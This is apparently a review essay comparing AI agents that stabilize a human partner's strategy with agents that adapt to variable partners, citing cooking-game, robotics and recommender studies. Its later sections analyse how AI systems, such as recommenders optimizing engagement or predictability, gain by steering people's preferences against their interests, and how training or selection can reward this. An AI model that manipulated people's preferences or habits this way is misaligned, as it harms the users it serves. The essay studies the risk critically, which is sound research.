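| Circle (Unequal) | The same, starting nearer to two unstable positions than to the stable one | End the interaction outside the circle |
| Driving | Pass a slower car without a collision | Move into the left lane early enough for the other driver to react |
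| Sawyer-Reach | Move a robot arm to the goal the partner has chosen | Finish with the arm above a certain height |
| Detour Speaker-Listener | Work out from the partner's messages which of three goals is correct | Pass near the partner on the way |

Wang and colleagues compared SILI with five other agents. Oracle had access to the partner's true strategy. LILI, the earlier method SILI builds on, modeled how the partner's strategy changes but had no stability reward. SMiRL was rewarded for reaching states similar to those it had already visited. Stable was SILI with β set to 1. SAC used a standard learning algorithm with no model of the partner.

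SILI earned about as much task reward as Oracle across the tasks, and clearly more than the other agents, even though it did not see the partner's strategy. In Driving, it was the only method that learned to avoid every collision.

SILI also beat Oracle in Detour Speaker-Listener. The partner in this task knows the correct goal and sends the listener a message about it. Unless the listener passes near the speaker, the code linking messages to goals changes with probability one half. Oracle could see which code was in use, but it still had to learn what each message meant under each code while the codes kept changing. By about the 250th interaction, SILI had learned to make this detour and keep the code fixed, so it then had only one code to learn. Wang and colleagues gave the agent a signal whenever the code changed in this task, so the result doesn't depend on the encoder.

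The speaker task is the best evidence for the engineering view because it separates the effect of a stable partner from the effect of knowing the partner's strategy. In the single-decision kitchen, an agent that always knew the human's choice lost no reward to guessing. In the speaker task, knowing the partner's strategy was not enough, because the agent also had to learn a good response to it, and a steady partner gave it more practice with the same strategy.

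Circle (Unequal) tests whether stabilizing a partner can be worthwhile even in a less favorable position. The agent starts close to two positions that the partner soon leaves and farther from one where it can make the partner stay. SILI led the partner to the distant position and kept it there, while the agents that failed to stabilize the partner chased it between the nearer two. In the kitchen calculation, a human who always does the less valuable job likewise ranked ahead of one who chooses by coin toss.

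### When the steady strategy is a poor one

Wang and colleagues state a condition under which stabilizing a partner should not reduce the task reward in the long run. The agent must be able to hold the partner at a strategy that is at least as valuable as any other when the agent gives its best response to each. In most of their tasks all the strategies were equally valuable, so the condition held automatically. Circle (Unequal) was the exception, and they call for more work on such cases.

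The four-convention example shows what can happen when the condition fails. Suppose a match under any of the four conventions earns 1 point, but the agent can hold the partner only to a fifth convention, which earns 0.6. Stabilizing then earns 0.6 points per round, which is more than the pair would average if the partner redrew every 3 rounds (0.5) but less than if it redrew every 4 (0.625). If the partner redrew only every 30 rounds, stabilizing would lose the pair more than a third of its reward. A designer would need to know both the value of the steady strategy and how often the partner would otherwise redraw.

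SILI's objective rewards stability for its own sake, so it doesn't make this comparison reliably. With β at 0.5 and the categorical version of the stability reward, avoiding one penalty for a change counts for as much as one point of task reward, even after the agent has learned all it needs to know about the partner. Wang and colleagues found that changing β during training can help, since the agent can learn to stabilize first and concentrate on the task later. If the weight on stability falls to zero by the end of training, the agent also no longer has a reason to hold a partner to an inferior strategy.

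Results for LILI suggest why designers might want a separate stability reward. LILI maximized task reward over many interactions, so it could have learned to stabilize its partner whenever that raised this reward, but it mostly did not. In the speaker task, a fixed code would eventually have raised its task reward. LILI began to keep the code fixed at around the 1,250th interaction but then stopped, because doing so lowered its task reward before it had learned to use the fixed code.

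LILI also learned other kinds of influence. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), it played air hockey against a robot that always aimed away from the spot where LILI had last blocked. LILI blocked 91 percent of the last 100 shots, compared with 44 percent for SAC. It received a bonus for blocks on the left, and it drew 41 percent of shots there by getting the opponent to alternate between the left and the middle. A version of LILI that ignored its influence on later shots faced an even spread. The rules prevented the opponent from settling on one target, so LILI gained by steering it into a useful pattern.

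In all seven of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the partner followed a script that included some simple way to make it stay put. No humans took part. The scripts had no interests of their own, so the experiments measure the agent's gains but not any loss to the partner from being stabilized. The results show that stabilizing a partner can benefit the agent when there is a reliable way to do it. The experiments did not test whether people offer one.

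### Attempts with people

People have proved harder to influence in this way than scripted partners. Xie and colleagues planned to test LILI against human air hockey players but found it too brittle, because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when people shot less precisely than the robot. They instead tested the version that ignored its influence on later shots, which blocked 29 of 40 shots by one expert player, compared with 18 of 40 for SAC.

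Apart from studies that steered people in Overcooked, the closest evidence comes from robotics. In *RILI*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) tested SILI with people. A robot arm pushed four colored blocks toward a participant, who stacked them into a tower. The robot earned more if the blocks ended up in a particular order, which the participant did not know. It could influence the order only by varying how close it placed each block. Each of the 18 participants built 35 towers with either SILI or the team's own method, RILI, which learns to recognize several ways a partner might react.

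RILI's reward rose while SILI's fluctuated without settling, and the difference over the last five towers was statistically significant. SILI was designed to steady its partner, but it made people's choices more variable. It often placed all four blocks at about the same distance, so people had no closest block to start with and built towers in random orders.

The study was small, and the team that ran it had designed the competing method. The participants also had instructions about how to build, such as from the top down or from the middle out, but did not always follow them. They did not know which tower was the robot's goal, and could simply have built it if they had, so the task was not a fair test of two partners pursuing a goal they both understood.

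Simulations point to a more general weakness in SILI, which assumes that a partner's strategy may change but the rules behind the changes stay the same. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) tested simulated partners whose rules had a 1 percent chance of changing after each interaction. In a version of the circle game with roughly 300 different sets of rules over 30,000 interactions, SILI and LILI did no better than an agent that always went to the middle of the circle. RILI came close to an agent that could see where the partner was.

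The same work left SILI out of its experiments with people because LILI had done better in pilot tests with simulated humans, and because the tasks called for partners who kept changing their strategies, which SILI is designed to prevent. In a game of tag, for instance, a player who always hides in the same place soon loses.

Influence over people can also wear off. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had people drive a simulated car alongside an autonomous one designed to slow them down. The design relied on people always responding to the autonomous car's moves in the same way. Each of the 55 participants, 45 online and 10 in the laboratory, met the car 12 times in each of three road settings. Many yielded at first, but by the end they had learned to ignore the car or get around it.

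Sagheb and colleagues did maintain a robot's influence in two later studies by having it account for how people adapt. In one, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone. In the other, 20 people drove alongside an autonomous car, meeting it 30 times in each of two settings. The drone was deliberately hard to predict, switching at random between giving way early and late. Participants also rated the successful car as less predictable than the two cars it was compared with. Adding random noise to the original car's movements did not preserve its influence, so unpredictability alone was not enough.

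The goals in the driving studies were partly opposed: the car got more reward when the person slowed down, and the person got more by making progress. People therefore had a reason to resist the car's influence that a partner with a shared reward would not have, so the fading of that influence may be weak evidence about a cooperative kitchen. The remedy of keeping the agent hard to predict doesn't carry over easily either, because when the two share a reward, the human's wrong guesses about the agent lower the agent's score too.

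## The case for an agent that adapts to a variable partner

An agent that cannot make people stick to one strategy can still get better at responding to the strategies they use. Researchers who favor this approach accept that a variable partner lowers the agent's expected reward, but they treat the loss as a shortcoming of the agent. If the agent finds out what the human is about to do, or learns to respond well to more kinds of behavior, the loss shrinks and the human can keep working as before.

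### Asking first

When the human chooses by coin toss, knowing the choice in advance is worth 3 points per round to the agent, so asking before each round is worthwhile if the interruption loses fewer than 3 points. When the human fetches 90 percent of the time, the answer is worth only 0.6 points, so the agent should not ask when the interruption loses a full point.

Asking also reduces what an agent could gain by stabilizing its partner. In the example with four equally good conventions, the pair loses 15 matches over 30 rounds if the partner redraws every 3 rounds, and 1.5 if the partner redraws every 30. Suppose the agent can ask about each new convention, and each question loses the pair half a match. The losses fall to 5 matches and 0.5, so the advantage of the steadier partner drops from 13.5 matches to 4.5. If asking lost the pair no matches, that advantage would disappear.

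However, the human has to be able to answer. A person who decides at the last moment has nothing to report yet, so answering requires them to decide earlier, which slightly changes how they work. People may also change their minds, which makes an answer less useful, just as a glance is less useful when it is unreliable. Finally, answering takes effort. Macke and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that fetches tools for a physician, who would rather not talk to it but may put up with an occasional question.

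### Choosing the question

Before asking its teammate a question, the agent should work out whether it will soon learn the answer by watching. Macke and colleagues measure how soon with the Expected Divergence Point (EDP). Suppose the teammate follows policy π₂ and the agent wants to rule out policy π₁. The divergence point is the first step at which the teammate takes an action it would never take under π₁. The EDP is the average divergence point over all the ways π₂ might play out from the current state.

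In their example, a teammate on a grid stands four columns west of two goals, one row south of the first and three rows north of the second. It picks at random among the shortest routes to its goal. To reach the northern goal, it must take four steps east and one step north, and the northward step is equally likely to be any of the five. That step rules out the southern goal, so the EDP is 3. To reach the southern goal, it must take four steps east and three steps south, and the first southward step comes at step 2 on average.

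An agent whose routes separate at step four would consider asking if it planned for the worst case, in which the teammate reveals its goal only at step five. Based on the EDP, it should set off without asking, because the teammate will probably have revealed its goal by step four. If the teammate is still walking east at that point, the agent can recalculate and ask.

The agent can compute the EDP by working backward. The value in each state is one step, plus the average value of the states that follow if the teammate's next action fits both policies.

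The EDP also helps the agent decide what to ask. Each possible question has the form "Is your goal one of these?" and lists a different set of goals. For each goal the teammate might have, the algorithm counts the steps at which the agent expects not to know which action to take because another possible goal calls for a different one. It then estimates how much each question would reduce this count, averaged over the possible answers and weighted by how likely each goal seems. The agent asks the best question if its value exceeds the penalty for asking it.

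Macke and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated worker who walked to one of 50 workstations while a helper collected the right tool from one of five toolboxes. Fifty stations allow about a quadrillion questions, so the algorithm searched for a good one instead of checking them all. Over 100 random layouts, it did about as well as simpler rules when the penalty for asking a question didn't depend on its length, and much better when each station named added to the penalty. It asked 23 percent fewer questions when the penalty per station was half a step than when it was zero.

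The simulated worker always answered truthfully and took a shortest route. With people, the helper would sometimes rule out the true goal because someone had taken a detour.

### Training with varied partners

When the partners cannot talk, the agent has to infer what the human is doing from the human's actions and have a good response ready. Early Overcooked agents could do neither. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one of three kinds of agent. Two kinds had trained only with other agents. The third had practiced with a model that imitated recorded human players. It scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. It used both pots in Asymmetric Advantages, and it could either lead or follow in Coordination Ring. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because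 real people learned to work around the inflexible agents.

That experiment left open whether the agent needed human data or just more varied practice. Strouse and colleagues tried varied practice alone, in a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved a copy of each one untrained, half trained and fully trained. The different starting points led to different conventions, and the three stages gave different levels of skill. They then trained a new agent with all 96 frozen copies as its partners.

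In their study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds with a changing series of agents. People delivered more soups with the new agent than with any of the alternatives, including an agent trained with a model of human play, and they also preferred it as a partner. Variety in the skill of its training partners was essential. When the researchers left out the untrained and half-trained partners, the agent's deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per round.

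Practice with many partners does not guarantee that an agent learns to tell them apart. Suppose half the training partners in the two-job kitchen always fetch and half always plate. An agent that treats them all alike does best by always plating, for an average of 5 points per round. An agent that watches its partner in the first round and then adjusts averages 5 in that round and 8 in every later one, for an average of 7.7 over ten rounds. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) warn in *NestRL* that training with diverse partners can produce the first kind of agent, which does tolerably with everyone and may ignore its partner entirely.

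### Agents that adapt during play

Several methods from 2026 aim to produce the second kind. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) began with 36 simulated partners, each with a hidden preference, such as avoiding dishes or standing still, and trained a separate best response to each. It then trained a single network to predict what the matching best response would do, given recordings of up to five earlier rounds with the same partner. When the network meets a new partner, it starts with no recordings, collects them as it plays, and uses them to adapt without further training.

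Biswas and colleagues wanted an agent that could work with partners who adapt to it. In their kitchen task, two cooks can make any of three salads, but both must contribute an ingredient to the same one, and they cannot talk. The researchers first trained a set of partners to adapt to simple cooks who never changed recipe, then froze those partners and trained the agent with them. Other adaptive agents, which had practiced only with unchanging cooks, succeeded about 95 percent of the time with such cooks but only 35 to 56 percent with partners who adapted to them.

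In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their agent, CECP, also learned to predict the kitchen's next state, which requires anticipating the partner's move. It learned to adjust to its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the nearest pot holds one onion and a farther pot holds two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to drop its onion in the nearest pot and rely on the partner to help fill it. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the farther pot and complete that soup itself.

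All three teams tested their agents with people.

| Study | People | What each person played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Chuang and colleagues | 36 | Eight rounds with each of four agents in Coordination Ring | 63.5 points on average, compared with 53.0, 51.0 and 40.5 |
| Biswas and colleagues | 25 | Two sets of five rounds with each of two agents | A salad delivered in 79.6% of rounds, compared with 52.0% |
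| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | One round with each of six agents, in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit | Highest average score of the six |

The result for CooT is the least certain of the three, because the reported margins around its score (9.5 points) and the runner-up's (5.1) overlap. Participants also rated it only slightly more adaptive than the runner-up (3.1 to 2.9). But 18 of the 36 participants chose it as the best partner, and no other agent got more than eight votes.

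CECP outscored four agents that had trained in the kitchen where people played, although CECP had never trained there. Participants also rated it the most adaptive. They played only one short round with each agent, so the study shows how quickly the agent adapts but not how well it performs over a long partnership.

The NestRL study gives the clearest evidence of adaptation during play, because the pair's success rate rose from round to round with NestRL and stayed flat with the rival agent, PACE. But PACE had trained only with unchanging partners. In simulation, PACE's success with adaptive partners rose from 56 to 83 percent when it trained with adaptive partners too, so the training partners probably mattered more than the agent's design.

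However, NestRL's agent also led its partner. With simulated partners, it committed to a recipe first in about 80 percent of rounds, and the partner went along with its choice in 84 percent of those. People may therefore have done some of the adapting in the human study. *NestRL* presents the agent's leading as useful initiative, while *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) makes steering the team an explicit aim.

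### Randomness in training

Designers can also make agents more compatible with strangers without assembling a varied set of partners. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used ordinary self-play but gave the agents a large bonus for keeping their choices random, a technique called entropy regularization.

One of their examples is a game in which two players each choose one of three actions:

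| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Second** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Third** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary self-play agents settle on the first or the second action, depending on chance events early in training. Agents from separate training runs therefore earn 2 together half the time and lose 2 the other half, for an average of zero. With a large enough bonus for randomness, neither player can commit to the first or second action. The third action earns the most against a partner who is equally likely to choose either, so agents in every training run come to favor it. After training, the designer removes the randomness by making each agent always take the action it favors, and any two agents then earn 1.

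Forkel and colleagues proved that, in an idealized form of training, a large enough bonus leads to the same pair of policies from any starting point. These policies treat interchangeable options alike. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, the average score of separately trained pairs rose from 15.45 to 24.45 when the researchers raised the weight on the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05. Agents that had trained together scored about 24.5 with either weight. In the four-player game, the average for separately trained agents rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

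Adding randomness during training makes agents better partners because it changes which convention they learn. This is consistent with the convexity argument, which implies that some fixed partner is always at least as good as a random one, because that argument concerns how a partner behaves when the agent works with it. The bonus adds randomness during training, and the designer removes that randomness before the agents meet. In the experiments, agents trained with a large bonus scored much higher in Hanabi and Overcooked after the designers removed the randomness than before, which also fits the convexity argument.

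The method can fail when a good plan depends on a reliable partner. In another of the team's games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can give up some points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. If showing the animal takes away 3 points, it is better than ending the game as long as Bob then guesses right more than 70 percent of the time. If it takes away 8, Bob has to be right more than 95 percent of the time. High-entropy training taught the agents to show the animal when the deduction was 3 points. When it was 8, Bob's choices during training were too random for Alice to rely on, so the agents learned to end the game for 1 point, even though showing the animal would have earned 2.

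Forkel and colleagues paired their agents only with one another. Two agents could coordinate almost perfectly with each other and still confuse a human partner, because a person has not had the same training.

### The cost of covering every partner

Supporters of stabilizing can reply that no training population covers everyone. If a task involves ten separate two-way choices, such as which pot to use first and which way to walk around the counter, there are 1,024 possible conventions, and 32 partners can represent at most about 3 percent of them. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that complex games might require an unrealistically large population. CooT's performance in Coordination Ring was 24 percent lower when it trained with 12 partners instead of 36.

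A policy meant for everyone may also be mediocre with each person. In the three-action game, the third action is safe with any partner, but it earns only half what a pair could earn by settling on either of the other two. CooT adapts to each partner, but with unfamiliar simulated partners it earned on average only 57 percent as much as a best response trained for that partner. The figure ranged from 30 percent in Counter Circuit to 96 percent in a kitchen where the cooks mostly worked apart.

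Adapting also takes time. When Wang, Chuang and colleagues swapped one simulated partner for another with different preferences, CooT took one to six rounds to recover. Giving it more than five rounds of history made it perform worse, which they attribute to outdated information. With a partner who changed habits every three rounds, such an agent would often respond to habits the partner had already dropped.

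The best answer to these objections is that an agent needs to tell partners apart only when they call for different responses. In the two-job kitchen, a human can fetch with any probability from 0 to 1, but the agent has only two sensible responses. It should plate if the probability is above 0.375 and fetch if it is below. In the tool-fetching task, the helper can start walking once it knows which toolbox to visit, even if it can't yet tell which of several workstations the worker is heading for. Varied kitchens can also make up for a small population of training partners. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent with only six partners, each saved at three stages.

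The 57 percent figure is also a demanding standard, since a designer cannot train a tailored agent for a stranger. The best of the rival methods reached 44 percent by the same measure. An adaptive agent needs to be trained only once, whereas a stabilizing agent has to influence each new person, which has proved difficult. However, none of these studies with people included a stabilizing agent such as SILI, so the evidence for preferring adaptation is indirect.

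This answer is weaker when each kind of partner needs a different response and those responses are hard to learn, as they were for Oracle in the speaker-listener task.

### The gain that remains

Even an agent that adapted perfectly, always knowing what the human was about to do without losing any reward to find out, could still gain from a change in the human's behavior. With the coin-tossing human, this knowledge reduces the possible gain from 5 points to 2. With a human who fetches with probability p, an informed agent could still gain 4(1 − p) points if the human always fetched instead.

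| Chance that the human fetches | Reward when guessing | Reward with free information | Further gain if the human always fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |

The remaining gain is largest with the human who always plates. That human is perfectly predictable, so information is worth nothing to the agent, and all of the possible gain comes from getting the human to do the other job. When the human's options are equally valuable, as in the four-convention example, an agent with free information has nothing more to gain.

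Improving the agent's skill can sometimes close the gap. The pair earns only 6 points when the human plates, perhaps because the agent is slow at fetching onions. If engineers made it faster, so that both divisions of labor earned 10, an informed agent would earn 10 with the coin-tosser too and would have no reason to prefer a human who always fetched. Asking would then be worth 5 points per round instead of 3. But if the pair earns less because the human is slow at plating, a better agent may not help, and it would still expect a higher score if it could get the human to fetch.

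## The case that the gain is an incentive to manage people

Some writers see a danger in the gain that remains even when an agent adapts perfectly. This gain gives the agent an incentive to change the human whenever doing so raises the score, even if the human wouldn't want the change.

### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell makes the best-known version of the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He considers a social media algorithm that selects posts to maximize clicks. Russell argues that the algorithm gets more clicks if it changes users' preferences to make their clicks easier to predict, instead of only finding posts they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he thinks such algorithms are partly responsible for the resurgence of fascism and the weakening of democracies.

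A more predictable user clicks more often, which follows from the calculation for a single decision. Suppose that at any moment a user wants either politics or sport, and clicks a post only if it matches. The algorithm can't tell which the user wants. If the two are equally likely, it gets a click half the time. If the user wants politics 90 percent of the time, it can show only politics and get a click 90 percent of the time.

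A user who wanted sport 90 percent of the time would be worth just as much to the algorithm as an equally predictable user with extreme political views, so predictability alone doesn't explain why the algorithm would favor extreme politics. That part of the argument depends on whether users with extreme views are easier to predict.

As in the kitchen, an algorithm that always correctly predicted what the user wanted would gain nothing by making the user's wishes more regular. It could still gain by getting the user to spend more time on the platform. A highly capable system may therefore have less incentive to make people more predictable than to move them toward more profitable behavior.

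### Clicks and shared rewards

In the cooking game, the human and the agent receive the same points. But a platform earns money from clicks and viewing time, while the user may get enjoyment, information or nothing of value. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that people may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or to check whether it is true. We can't reliably tell these reasons apart from viewing time alone.

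Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere found a gap of this kind on X, formerly Twitter. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *斯坦福大学研究* that they collected the feeds of 715 US users and surveyed the users' values. The algorithm tended to show people posts that conflicted with their values, and these posts were more likely to draw replies. X's former head of product said the company had since cut recommendations of these posts by an order of magnitude.

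An agent with a truly shared reward would gain nothing by provoking its partner. But a cook might hate fetching onions, and the score might ignore this. An agent that gets the cook to fetch them in every round would then earn the pair 10 points per round, while the cook may be worse off. The critics' argument therefore applies to cooperative agents to the extent that their score leaves out what their partners care about.

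Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) describes Russell's remedy as building machines that seek only to satisfy human preferences and remain uncertain what those preferences are. But Krueger and colleagues warn that a system trained on human feedback could also improve its results by changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Designers would still have to decide whether to count the preferences a person had before meeting the machine or those they have afterward.

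### Learning and steering

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) express the argument mathematically. They consider a firm that wants to predict people accurately, and distinguish between a model's ex-ante and ex-post loss. The ex-ante loss is the model's error on data about how people behave now. The ex-post loss is its error after the firm starts using it and people react.

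Let R(φ,θ) be the average loss of model θ when people behave as they do under model φ. If the firm replaces φ with θ, its loss after people react is

R(θ,θ) = R(φ,θ) + [R(θ,θ) − R(φ,θ)].

The firm can reduce R(φ,θ) by learning, which means fitting its model more closely to present behavior. It can reduce the term in brackets by steering, which means moving people toward behavior that scores higher on its objective. Here the objective is accuracy, so the firm gains by steering people toward behavior it can predict.

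Suppose that users of a video platform currently choose music 60 percent of the time and cooking 40 percent. The platform predicts the same choice for everybody and puts that video first. When it puts music first, 70 percent of users choose music, and when it puts cooking first, 90 percent choose cooking.

| Prediction | Error on present behavior | Change when people react | Error after people react |
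|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 40% | −10 points | 30% |
| Cooking | 60% | −50 points | 10% |

A firm that considers only users' present behavior predicts music and ends up with a 30 percent error rate. If it also considers how users will react, it predicts cooking and ends up with a 10 percent error rate, even though cooking describes what users want now less accurately than music does.

The firm that correctly anticipates reactions can never do worse than the other, because it could always choose the same model. If people don't react, it does no better. Hardt and Jagadeesan's team also prove a limit on the gain. They define performative power, P, as the largest average change in people's behavior that any of the firm's available actions could cause. The gain from anticipating reactions is at most 4LP, where L measures how sharply the loss can change as behavior changes. If each wrong prediction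 has a loss of 1 and the firm can change only one choice in a hundred, P is 0.01 and anticipating reactions can lower the error rate by at most 4 percentage points. In the video example, P is at least 0.5, so the limit is at least 2, which has no effect because an error rate can't exceed 1.

In one market model, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce that power to zero. An employee who has to work with one AI system is closer to the monopoly case than someone who can switch systems.

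A firm may also fail to find the gain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain that repeated retraining can settle on a model that best fits the behavior it produces, even though another model would have a lower loss. In the video example, a platform that starts with music sees 70 percent of users choose music, retrains, and predicts music again. Its data doesn't show that cooking would work better. To find that out, it would have to experiment or model how people react.

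Predictions also don't always make people more predictable. When a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and make the forecast wrong. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) discusses a job center that offers training to people it expects to remain unemployed long-term. If the training works, they find jobs sooner and the prediction fails. A system scored only on accuracy would have an incentive not to help them.

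### Simulated users with changing preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that could gain by making its users less random. Each user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle, and the user values an item more the closer it lies to that direction. The user picks an item with probability proportional to the item's share of the feed multiplied by e^(βv), where v is the item's value to the user.

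A higher β makes the user more likely to pick the most valuable item. If a feed contains equal shares of two items worth 1 and 0, the user picks the better one 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 98 percent when β is 4. The team made β depend on the user's preferences, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a peak of 4 at 270 degrees. Users started near 130 degrees and gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy more easily.

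One recommender maximized engagement at each step, while another used reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement over time. Engagement was the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences. The researchers then valued the same choices under the preferences users had at the start, and under those they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
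|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three measures in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by concentrating users in one region of the circle. Their choices there had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The step-by-step recommender moved users in the same way but less strongly, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it.

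This simulation is closer to a shared reward than Russell's example is. The recommender was maximizing what users valued at each step. The conflict was between users' earlier and later preferences.

Initial preferences are not a neutral standard, however, because a measure based on them would treat a new love of opera as a loss. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed. They also chose the set-up so that the long-term recommender would act on its incentive. The results show how the incentive can work but include no estimate of how often it operates on real platforms.

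### When an incentive shapes behavior

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior increases the reward it receives during training. Making users more predictable is one of the paper's examples of such a behavior. Acting on an incentive isn't necessarily manipulation. For instance, a program that selects math exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it needs that incentive to be useful.

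An incentive to manage people generally affects what an agent learns only if the agent can affect its partner, its objective covers the period in which the effect increases reward, and its training exposes it to the effect. Training with frozen partners removes much of this incentive.

An agent can't change a frozen partner's policy, but it can still influence the partner's actions. Suppose a frozen cook goes straight to the onions when the path is clear and wanders when something blocks it. The agent can learn to keep the path clear, which makes the cook more predictable. If the frozen partner reacts to the agent's choices, the agent can learn to influence it more strongly. The partners in the NestRL study reacted in this way, and the agent learned to lead them.

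An agent's incentive to influence people depends on how long a period its objective covers, because influence often takes time to raise the score. Suppose the agent can give up 3 points in one round to teach the coin-tossing human always to fetch, and that from the next round on, the pair earns 10 points instead of 5. Teaching the human loses 3 points over one round but gains 2 over two rounds, so an agent that maximizes the score of a single round should not do it. An agent trained only on separate rounds with frozen partners therefore has no reason to try to change a person's future habits.

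Such an agent also has no opportunity to learn how, because it never observes a partner forming a lasting habit in response to its actions. Even with that opportunity, an agent may not learn. LILI had a long horizon and partners who reacted to it, but it mostly failed to learn to stabilize them.

The protection that frozen partners provide can disappear if designers change how they train or select agents. Krueger and colleagues call this way of hiding incentives potentially brittle and illustrate the danger with a simulated news recommender whose only task is to predict clicks. Showing an article increases users' interest in similar articles, and users who dislike the top article become less likely to return. When an outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also shifted faster and further.

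The same team tried to remove the incentive by rotating recommenders among separate groups of users, so that no recommender would benefit from its own influence. This worked well in the simplest tests but not in the news simulation.

A similar loop could operate in the kitchen. Suppose a company trains 20 agents with frozen partners, lets each work with people for a month, and keeps the agents with the highest scores. Some of these agents may have scored well because they happened to give people more convenient habits. If so, the company would be selecting for influence that no agent had learned to seek. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about platforms that repeatedly retrain and adjust their recommenders to increase profits.

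### Evidence from real platforms

The main objection to Russell's argument is that there is little field evidence that recommenders simplify people to make them easier to predict. Changing someone's tastes is slow and uncertain, whereas matching posts to existing tastes brings clicks immediately. An algorithm could therefore improve for years without learning to gain clicks by changing people.

There is good evidence that feeds can influence people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved opinions on several issues in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following the conservative activist accounts they had found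 through it. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss the influence it has already had.

The results give less support to the claim about extremism. The algorithm had no significant effect on party identification or on affective polarization, which is hostility toward the other political side. The experiment also doesn't show that the algorithm promoted conservative posts because they made users easier to predict.

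A recommender can also have lasting effects simply by learning from what people do. In the field experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign first changed what users did, and the recommender then learned from the new behavior. Users' feeds and engagement remained different after the campaign ended.

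Findings also conflict on whether recommendations narrow people's choices. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cites some studies in which individuals explored more widely while overall demand became more concentrated, and others in which individuals' choices narrowed. Only narrower individual choices would fit Russell's account.

The closest commercial example of a system that benefits from regular behavior is the audio recommender in *Impatient Bandits* (2025). It estimates both the chance that a user will try an item and how strong a listening habit the user is likely to form, and it favors items likely to become habits. In repeated trials with users, this increased engagement with the app. The designers chose the long-term objective openly, and a person who returns to a favorite podcast every week may be glad of the habit.

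Such objectives are becoming more common, so more systems may meet the condition about time. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how hard it is to optimize directly for whether users keep coming back, and instead uses earlier signals that predict it. But users can also manage the algorithm. In the laboratory experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), people changed their behavior to influence what the system would show them later.

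A direct test of Russell's claim would use a fixed model to predict people's choices before and after they used a recommender, and do the same for people who used a random feed. Because the model is fixed, any greater improvement in its accuracy for the recommender group would have to come from changes in the people.

### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

An experiment with AI predictions comes close to this design, although it involved no recommender. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people a choice between taking only Box B and taking both Box A and Box B. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI system had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already settled, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In reality,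 the researchers had fixed the predictions in advance.

Many people still gave up the extra dollar. In one of the studies, 45 percent took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15 percent when a random generator determined the contents. Chatting with an assistant built on GPT-4.1 before choosing made little difference, with 42 percent of those participants doing the same.

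In Study 4, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result after each round. The AI always predicted "only Box B" for 100 of them and "both boxes" for the other 101. Over the five rounds, the overall accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent.

The rise came from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both boxes". By the final round, only 30.6 percent of that group were still taking Box B alone. Ordinary learning may explain much of the change, because people in this group received nothing if they took only Box B and $1 if they took both. Study 4 had no group that played five rounds with a random generator, so it can't separate the influence of the AI's supposed foresight from that of the payoffs.

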